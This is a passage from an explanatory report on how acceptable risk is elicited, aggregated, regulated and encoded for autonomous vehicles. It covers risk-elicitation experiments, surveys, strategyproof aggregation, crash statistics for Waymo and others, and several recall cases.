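The designer also can't easily measure one person's distortions in a lottery game and subtract them from her answers about crashes. When Pedroni and colleagues fitted prospect theory to three of their tasks, the typical participant weighed losses 1.64 times as heavily as gains in one task and only 0.43 times as heavily in another. Each individual's fitted values barely correlated between tasks.

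### Rewarding truthful answers

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury demonstrated it in 2002 with a list of ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each gamble has a 10% chance of paying its higher amount, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points with each choice until it reaches 100%.

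Someone who cares only about the average payoff should choose the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switch to the riskier one. In the fourth row, the averages are $1.76 for the safer gamble and $1.60 for the riskier one, and in the fifth they are $1.80 and $1.98. People who switch later are more cautious. At the end, the experimenter picks one row at random and plays the gamble the participant chose in that row for real money. Participants don't know which row will count, so they have a reason to answer every row truthfully.

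Holt and Laury then multiplied the payoffs by 20 or more. Participants became clearly more cautious when the larger sums were real, but hardly changed their choices when the sums were imaginary. If the same is true of crashes, surveys will make people look more tolerant of serious risks than they are.

In a second method, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, participants state a number directly. The number is usually a price, but it can also be a risk limit. Suppose a participant can earn $8 by accepting a gamble that costs her $80 with some probability. She states the highest probability she would accept, and the experimenter draws a probability at random. If the draw is at or below her limit, she has to play at the drawn probability. Otherwise she doesn't play.

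If her true limit is 10% but she claims 5%, a draw of 7% means she misses a gamble with an average profit of $2.40. If she claims 20% instead, a draw of 15% means she has to play a gamble with an average loss of $4. Her answer affects only whether she plays, not the odds, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating her limit.

Economists showed in the 1980s that both methods depend on the independence axiom, which the delivery owner's limit violates. Suppose he fills in a list of ten choices, one of which will be picked at random to take effect. If he chooses the fast route in one row and parks in the other nine, his crash probability is a tenth of 1 in 1,000, which is exactly his limit. He might therefore accept the fast route on the list, although he would refuse it as a single question.

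The more basic obstacle is that a lie can hurt a participant only if the gamble really takes place. To learn what probability of a fatal crash a resident accepts, a researcher would have to draw a probability and expose somebody to it. If 10,000 participants each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, one would die on average. The victim might also be a passer-by who never agreed to take part. Replacing death with a loss of money makes the study ethical, but Holt and Laury's result gives reason not to extrapolate from small stakes to large ones. Studies of driving therefore rely on simulators and imagined situations.

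### How people drive and how they want to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want an autonomous car that drives as they do. Fifteen students, most aged 18 to 24, drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. The route included merging onto an expressway, changing lanes behind a slow car, and turning at junctions.

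At a later session, the same students rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: an aggressive style, a defensive style, the student's own recorded driving, and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars so that nobody would recognise their own drive. After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car ahead and how early the driver braked before a junction.

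The students generally preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to think that the style they preferred was their own. Their beliefs about their own style had little correlation with how they had actually driven.

If a designer copies these students' driving, the car will be too aggressive for them. Asking them whether the car should drive as they do would not help either, because they would sincerely say yes but be mistaken about how they drive. But they can recognise the style they want when they ride in it, so their comparisons between rides should be more informative than their demonstrations.

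The study was small, and the participants faced no real danger. Some students may therefore have driven the simulator harder than they would drive a real car, which would exaggerate the gap. The preferred style also varied with the traffic situation, so one level of caution per person may not be enough. Passengers may want a gentler ride for comfort rather than because they accept less risk.

### Cars for other people

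The risks people accept also depend on whether they answer as citizens or as buyers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of nearly 2,000 US residents, who each received 25 cents. The surveys described emergencies in which a driverless car could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

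The next two surveys asked about buying as well as morality. In one, 259 participants were told what a car would do with them and a family member or another person on board, then rated how likely they were to buy it. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the other, 267 participants divided 100 points among different types of car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy.

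The last two surveys, of 376 and 393 people, asked about regulation. Average support for a law requiring such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, if it delays the adoption of cars that are safer overall.

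These results do not measure hypothetical bias directly, because the answers about buying were hypothetical too. They show that the same people give different answers to "what is right?" and "what would you own?", and that neither answer is obviously false. A person can sincerely believe that all cars should minimise deaths and still want an exception for her own family. If a designer asks customers what crash limit the delivery vehicle should meet, the wording of the question will partly determine whether they answer as parcel recipients or as pedestrians.

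Every option in the scenarios also had a certain outcome, so the surveys measure how people rank deaths but not what probability of death they accept.

A more vivid scenario can change how people respond. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, a virtual-reality driving study from 2017, participants could avoid hitting a group of virtual people by steering off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do so to save just one person, compared with 23% approval in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures choices and the second measures moral judgements. The virtual-reality participants also had to act quickly and could see the people in front of them, but driving off the cliff put them in no real danger.

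### Exaggerating to move the limit

Bonnefon and colleagues' survey participants would benefit if everyone else rode in cars that minimise deaths, which gives them a motive to recommend such cars whatever they plan to buy themselves. The motive is stronger when survey answers directly set a risk limit.

Suppose five people each state the highest crash rate they would accept for the delivery vehicle, in crashes per 100,000 trips. Their honest answers are 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The average is 10, which is the owner's 1 in 10,000. Now the most tolerant person, who wants 15, says 40 instead. The new average is

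$$\frac{5 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 40}{5} = 15.$$

One of the five people got exactly the limit he wanted by exaggerating. The most cautious person can't do the same. If the others answer honestly, she would have to report −20 to lower the average to the 5 she wants, but a crash rate can't be negative. Reporting 0 lowers the average only to 9. Averaging crash rates therefore gives tolerant people who exaggerate more power than cautious people who do.

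The median (the middle answer) is 10 in both cases. It stays at 10 even if the most tolerant person says 1,000, because he was already above the middle. He could move the median only by answering below 10, which would take it further from the 15 he wants. Likewise, the cautious person could move it only by answering above 10, which would make the limit less cautious. The person in the middle already has what she wants. Nobody gains by lying, as long as each person wants the limit to be as close as possible to their own. Procedures with this property are called strategyproof.

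The median ignores how strongly people feel, so a resident whose children play in the street counts the same as a customer in another town. If the company surveys three customers for every resident, the customers will decide the limit even if everyone answers honestly. The median also doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If hypothetical bias makes all five people claim to tolerate twice the risk they really accept, the median will also be twice as high as it should be.

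*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea when people's feedback has to determine a whole reward function instead of one number. The method estimates each person's reward weights, along with a range of plausible values around the estimate. It then takes the median of each weight across people and chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for unfavourable values within the ranges. The paper proves that this procedure is approximately strategyproof. Errors in the estimates and the cautious choice within wide ranges leave some room for manipulation. The paper also bounds, with high probability, how far the policy can fall short when everyone reports in whatever way serves them best.

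Part of the argument assumes that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately. In that case, essentially only the sign of a feature's weight matters, which indicates whether people want more or less of that feature. Exaggerating a weight without changing its sign does no harm, and occasionally helps by keeping an uncertain estimate from having the wrong sign.

Crash limits do not fit this assumption well. Everyone agrees that the weight on crashes is negative, but people disagree about its size. The delivery vehicle also cannot choose its speed and its crash risk separately, because the faster route is more dangerous. A rater who exaggerates the crash penalty can therefore change which route the vehicle takes, and the reassuring result about exaggeration does not cover that case. The median still limits the effect of one exaggerated answer.

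### Five questions that set a robot's caution

Current practice is often much simpler than any of these procedures. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, built a system that recommends routes and speeds to people who drive a ground vehicle by remote control over rough terrain. To adapt it to each operator's attitude to risk, they gave 15 operators a questionnaire with five items, each scored from 1 to 5. The items covered confidence in one's own control of the vehicle and the preferred balance between efficiency and safety. The total score placed each operator in one of three groups:

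| Score | Group | Operators | Average recommended speed | Smallest gap to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | Aggressive | 4 | 1.07 m/s | 0.18 m |
| 14 to 17 | Neutral | 6 | 0.68 m/s | 0.35 m |
| 5 to 13 | Conservative | 5 | 0.43 m/s | 0.62 m |

The system learns from recorded drives to produce five candidate maps of the cost of crossing each patch of ground and five maps of suitable speeds. For a conservative operator, it uses the highest of the five costs and the lowest of the five speeds at each point. For an aggressive one, it averages the five costs and uses the highest speed.

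Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire measured a real difference between operators. For an aggressive operator whose drives were left out of training, the recommended paths were on average 0.17 metres from the operator's own with the aggressive setting and 0.61 metres with the conservative one. For a conservative operator, the averages were 0.58 metres with the aggressive setting and 0.15 metres with the conservative one. But this test included only one operator from each group, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

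A one-point difference on one answer can move an operator across a cut-off. An operator who scores 18 gets a recommended speed more than 50% higher than one who scores 17, and about half the clearance. The score also mixes skill with tolerance for risk. An expert who is confident of keeping control may land in the aggressive group even if she accepts no more risk of an accident than a nervous beginner. No group corresponds to an accident rate. The system combines its maps using the formula for conditional value at risk, but Meng and colleagues note that the setting is not a true probability.

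Some people may not want to state a limit at all. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people at an American university to rank four kinds of household robot, from one that acts entirely on its own to one that the user steers remotely. The participants read descriptions of tasks such as watering plants and preparing a snack for a child with allergies, but did not use a robot. They gave significantly more priority to keeping control when the risk was high. A parent who feels this way could state an acceptable rate of allergic reactions if a designer insisted, but would probably prefer to choose the snack themselves.

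## How do companies and regulators state the risk they accept?

Regulators have to decide whether a driverless car may use the road, even though people may give unstable answers about risk. Regulators and companies mostly state the risk they accept by comparing it with human drivers or by using legal phrases. Turning either into a numerical limit, such as the delivery owner's 1 crash in 10,000 trips, requires further choices.

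### Comparisons with a human driver

In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry said that an automated system should be licensed only if it can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). If a system meets this condition, the commission accepts the risks that technology cannot remove.

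This rule has no definite meaning until someone chooses which human drivers to compare the car with. The average for all drivers includes drunk drivers, driving in snow, and many old cars. It also includes every type of road, and in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest. A driverless car that used only the safest roads could have a lower death rate than the state average and still be more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

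The car's other equipment can also distort the comparison. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over a given distance. Over the same distance, a person driving a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80, and a computer driver in the same car has 90. The computer driver has 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, but more than a person driving the same car. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of a partly automated system in which early users' estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the system on than off, although its record still looked much better than the US fleet's.

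The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter comparison. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark. But nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the same difficulty with a benchmark of its own, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It compares its software with this driver in collision-avoidance tests, but not in its crash statistics.

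### Absence of unreasonable risk

US and EU regulators generally require an absence of unreasonable risk. In the US, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how useful the product is, how many people it exposes to harm, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. The UK usually requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which also means weighing costs and benefits. Koopman and Widen point out that regulators normally apply these tests to one dangerous feature at a time, often through a recall, and not to a vehicle's overall crash rate.

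Companies also use the phrase "unreasonable risk" in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is ready for the road. For its safety case, Waymo divides possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them before each release. Its public safety page describes this process and reports how much risk the cars have caused, but does not give the accident rate at which Waymo would consider the risk unreasonable.

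### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

A money value is more exact. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as the base year. Analysts use it to evaluate some new rules, according to the department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. For a one-in-a-million risk of death, it implies a price of

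$$\$14{,}200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$14.20.$$

If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, one of them dies on average, and a million payments of $14.20 add up to $14.2 million. The $14.2 million is the total for a small risk spread over many people, not the price of any particular person's life.

The value was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* required analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, to test how much their conclusions depended on the value used. Applying the same proportions to today's value would give a range of about $8 to $20 for a one-in-a-million risk.

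A developer could use the official value as a penalty, but that can be a much laxer standard than "no worse than a human driver". Suppose a robotaxi's reward is the $2 a mile it earns after running costs, minus $14.2 million for each death. On average, driving is then worth more than parking as long as the taxi causes fewer than one death per 7.1 million miles. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles, so driving would still be worth more than parking for a taxi roughly ten times as dangerous as ordinary traffic. Including injuries and damage would make the reward function stricter. The department uses its value to compare regulations, not to license vehicles, so the example doesn't reveal a flaw in the guidance.

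### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because denser areas tend to have more crashes.

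| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The first three pairs of counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human crash rate as exact, although it is uncertain. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags include no such correction.

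Waymo also describes a study relevant to the risk subsidy, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. The reductions were 88% and 92% compared with all vehicles, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Waymo's own researchers did most of the early analysis of its safety record. Even The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a firm defence of that record, concedes that third-party analysis would be more credible. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) have since published a third-party analysis, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and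 December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles in that period. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64, the interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 reportable Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

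IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate below that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and IIHS used human figures for whole urban areas, while Waymo weighted them by neighbourhood.

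The choice of comparison group has also caused a dispute in New York. The organisation Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo does not compare its cars with taxis or ride-hailing drivers, because it knows of no public data that cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

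### What an average can hide

Koopman and Widen consider a positive balance of risks necessary but not sufficient. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that passengers can be safer. A European Commission report from 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

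Koopman and Widen's second objection is that a computer driver should be held to the same standard of negligence as a human. A court does not excuse someone for running a red light while drunk just because he has driven perfectly for 40 years. They also doubt that the public will accept a repeated defect that the company could fix at reasonable cost, such as a tendency to crash at emergency scenes, even if the fleet is safer overall. In terms of a constrained Markov decision process, they want separate limits for different victims and kinds of misconduct, while a positive balance of risks limits only the total risk.

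Defenders of comparison with human drivers can break the average down by crash type and by who was involved. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) does this for Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo reports that none of the study's 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase. In the latest data, injury crash rates are 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists, so Waymo does not appear to have shifted risk onto either group as a whole.

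Koopman and Widen also worry that cautious robotaxis might brake unexpectedly, and that the drivers who hit them from behind would then be blamed. But in the same data, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones.

However, risk may have increased even when the data show no significant increase. Waymo's latest figures include 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected. Given chance variation, these counts are compatible with anything from a 68% reduction to a 31% increase. The breakdown omits smaller groups, such as children getting off school buses.

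Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* describes a matched study in which automated vehicles generally had fewer accidents than human drivers, but had accidents at 5.25 times the human rate at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times the human rate in turns. The figure for turns contrasts sharply with Waymo's record at intersections, which is a reason not to apply one company's results to the whole industry.

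Defenders also argue that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Waymo cites RAND Corporation modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A critic quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* replies that a drug company cannot avoid clinical trial rules by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

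The crash statistics are good evidence for letting Waymo's fleet operate, but they do not resolve the objection about negligence, because a crash rate cannot show whether a car should have entered a particular junction. A regulator can accept the fleet's overall record and still order the company to correct a specific behaviour.

### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. Suppose they occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To support a claim that the true rate is below $r$ at 95% confidence, a death-free record must be so long that a fleet with rate $r$ would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

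$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

The fleet therefore has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at the claimed rate.

| Claim | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|
| Safer than the US average (1 death per 74 million miles) | 222 million |
| Safer than the UK average (1 per 192 million) | 575 million |
| More than 10 times as safe as the US average | 2.2 billion |
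| More than 100 times as safe as the US average | 22 billion |

The target in the last row has a basis in research that Koopman and Widen cite. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that a broadly acceptable goal would be a hundredfold improvement. By the same formula, the delivery owner would need about 30,000 trips without a crash to support a claim that the crash risk is less than 1 in 10,000 per trip.

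A single death raises the requirement in the first row from 222 million miles to about 351 million. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman estimates that Waymo needs about a billion miles. At the US average rate, a billion miles would bring 13 or 14 deaths. Seven or fewer would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet was safer than that average.

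Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed the smallest figure in the table, but the company does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about them. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. A major update could change the risk, and the new version would have driven very few miles.

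Updates also undermine the assumption of independence. If a company installs the same faulty software in thousands of cars, several can crash before anyone withdraws it. A power cut that disables traffic lights can also affect many cars at once. A long record without deaths provides little evidence about such failures if none occurred during that period.

Companies therefore use other evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test covers crashes that people cause, but not new ones that only a computer would cause.

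Companies also expand in stages, using safe operation at one stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable and offer a statistical method for limiting its risk. Some risk remains because the early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

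### A planner with published rules for sharing risk

A developer can also write the accepted risk directly into the software and publish it. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates the risk each possible path poses to each person, based on the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. The planner combines a maximum acceptable risk with four other principles: reduce total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, and take account of who is responsible for the danger. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios and released the code.

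A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such rules interact. The car is passing a cyclist and has three possible paths, each with a risk measured in expected harm per million manoeuvres.

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Wide | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 |

The close path has the lowest total, but it exceeds the limit of 8 for any one person, so the planner rules it out. The planner then minimises the total plus a weight $w$ times the difference. The middle path scores $10 + 4w$ and the wide path $11 + w$, so the planner takes the wide path when $w$ is above 1/3. The weight determines how much extra total risk the planner accepts to share the risk more equally.

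Anyone with the published weight and maximum can repeat this calculation and object to the result, which an outsider can't do with "absence of unreasonable risk". The risk estimates may still be wrong, though, and a limit on each manoeuvre doesn't cap the risk of a whole trip. If a car makes ten manoeuvres, each with a 1 in a million risk for its passenger, the passenger's risk for the trip is about 1 in 100,000. The planner also needs a rule for emergencies in which every path exceeds the maximum.

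Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule for emergencies. Once a car is reasonably likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not choose a path that endangers anyone who was not already at risk. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit this rule may not minimise total harm, but it is easy to state and fits the German commission's refusal to trade one life against another.

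### What US companies have to disclose

US rules require much less openness than this. Companies certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no regulator approves the vehicles before they go on sale. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014. As of July 2026, IIHS found that companies did not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove or whether a person was supervising. As IIHS and Koopman and Widen describe them, these reporting rules do not require a company to state the accident rate it accepts.

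Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. When a company does not, outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate or compare that rate with a limit. They can still compare its mix of crash types with that of human drivers, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. This can reveal an unusual share of crashes in turns, for example. But it would not reveal that a company's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers in every category, because the mix would be the same.

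## Where have risk specifications failed in deployed systems?

Most companies that operate driverless cars or software agents do not publish their reward or cost functions, so outsiders cannot audit them as Knox and colleagues audited those in research papers. The best substitutes are reports written after failures. A US manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its software must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a report on the defect and the remedy. Federal investigators also publish findings on some crashes and near misses.

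A failure alone doesn't show that the specification was wrong. The delivery vehicle's owner accepts 1 crash in 10,000 trips, so a vehicle that exactly meets his limit will still crash sometimes. Blaming a reward, a cost or a rule requires a record of how the software reached its decision, and companies differ in how much they explain. NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect. When Tesla recalled a feature in 2022, it listed seven numbered conditions there. Waymo left the space blank or marked it "not reported" in its filings on utility poles, school buses and construction zones, although it described part of the mechanism elsewhere in each filing.

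### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla released a feature that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions where every driver has to stop. Tesla's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists the conditions. The feature had to be switched on, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h) with sufficient visibility, and it had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or bicycles nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

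Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature.

Of the recalls discussed here, this one most clearly documents a choice about risk. The software did what its designers intended, so a harsher crash penalty or more training would not have addressed the problem. The designers may have been right that the danger was small. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 metres. But the manoeuvre's safety depended on the car's ability to detect a cyclist. Tesla's remedy restored the rule that the car must stop completely before the junction, which works even when the sensors miss someone.

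The absence of known collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla did not state how many rolling stops its cars had made. Even a million stops without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 in a million. The filing did let outsiders see exactly which conditions Tesla had considered safe enough, which would have been much harder to work out from a set of tuned reward weights.

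### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The computer was driving, with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her movement history each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

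The software predicted an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, because the system often raised false alarms and needless emergency manoeuvres are dangerous. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would warn the safety driver and slow gradually. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's own emergency braking while its computer was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

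A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 18 metres in one second. Braking at 7 m/s² for that second would slow it to about 25 mph.

The delay implied a judgement about how much harm false alarms do compared with late responses, whether or not anyone calculated it. Suppose that 1 emergency alarm in 1,000 is real and that waiting a second eliminates all the false ones. The delay then reduces total harm only if 999 needless emergency manoeuvres do more damage than one late response to a real emergency. That could be true if an attentive driver is ready to brake during the delay, but in Tempe the driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

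Better perception would have helped most, because 5.6 seconds was ample time to stop. Uber later changed the rule, removing the delay and letting the car brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. A penalty that grows with impact speed gives a reason for that hard braking, but a limit on the probability of a crash does not, because braking cannot lower the probability once a crash is certain.

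### Waymo's low damage score

On 21 May 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. It had no passengers and nobody was injured. Waymo recalled the software and map used by 672 vehicles and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur if four things were true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
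- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would make the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing. The name suggests that it estimates how bad hitting an object would be. A planner needs such an estimate because a car should stop for a pole but not for a paper bag. If so, the low score is the closest thing in the public record to a wrong penalty in a deployed car, although it came from the perception system. Waymo called the low score a software error, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site.

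Raising every damage score would have been a poor fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner subtracts an object's damage score for hitting it and 5 for stopping somewhere less convenient. A paper bag scores 1 and the pole wrongly scores 2, so the car drives into either. Multiplying every damage score by 10 makes the car avoid the pole, but also paper bags. Correcting the pole's score to 500 makes the car avoid the pole without making it avoid paper bags.

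Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to its map. A hard edge works like a constraint because the car must not cross it, however harmless the object beyond it seems. The two remedies complement each other because the map cannot include a pole installed since its last update, and the software may misjudge an unusual pole that the map does include.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on a blog about the safety of autonomous systems, raises the question of how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing, and offers a partial answer. The car could probably drive down the middle of the alley safely, and the danger appeared only when it tried to pull over where the map wrongly showed a safe place. If each of the four conditions held in 1 encounter in 100, independently of the others, all four would coincide once in 100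 million encounters. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to encounter such a combination, but a reviewer reading a list of objects and their scores might notice the low score without a crash.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

Rules for making a car safe after a collision can do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she was seriously injured.

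Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. In its filing, the company blamed the collision detection system, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The rule fails when someone is under the car. Suppose that staying put does 1 unit of harm on average and dragging a person does 10,000. Staying put is then better whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the car has just hit something and its software cannot tell where it went, the software should rarely estimate the chance to be lower than that.

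A larger penalty for injuring pedestrians would not have helped, because the software had misjudged the collision and did not predict that the manoeuvre would injure anyone. Better perception would have helped, as would a default that keeps the car still after any collision that might involve a person until someone has checked. That default tolerates mistakes in perception, but it would leave some lanes blocked.

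Cruise estimated that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out a rate of one per 10 million miles. Engineers therefore had to foresee the situation. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that left out the dragging.

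### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too early. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the district's letter, which says that during one of these passes a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

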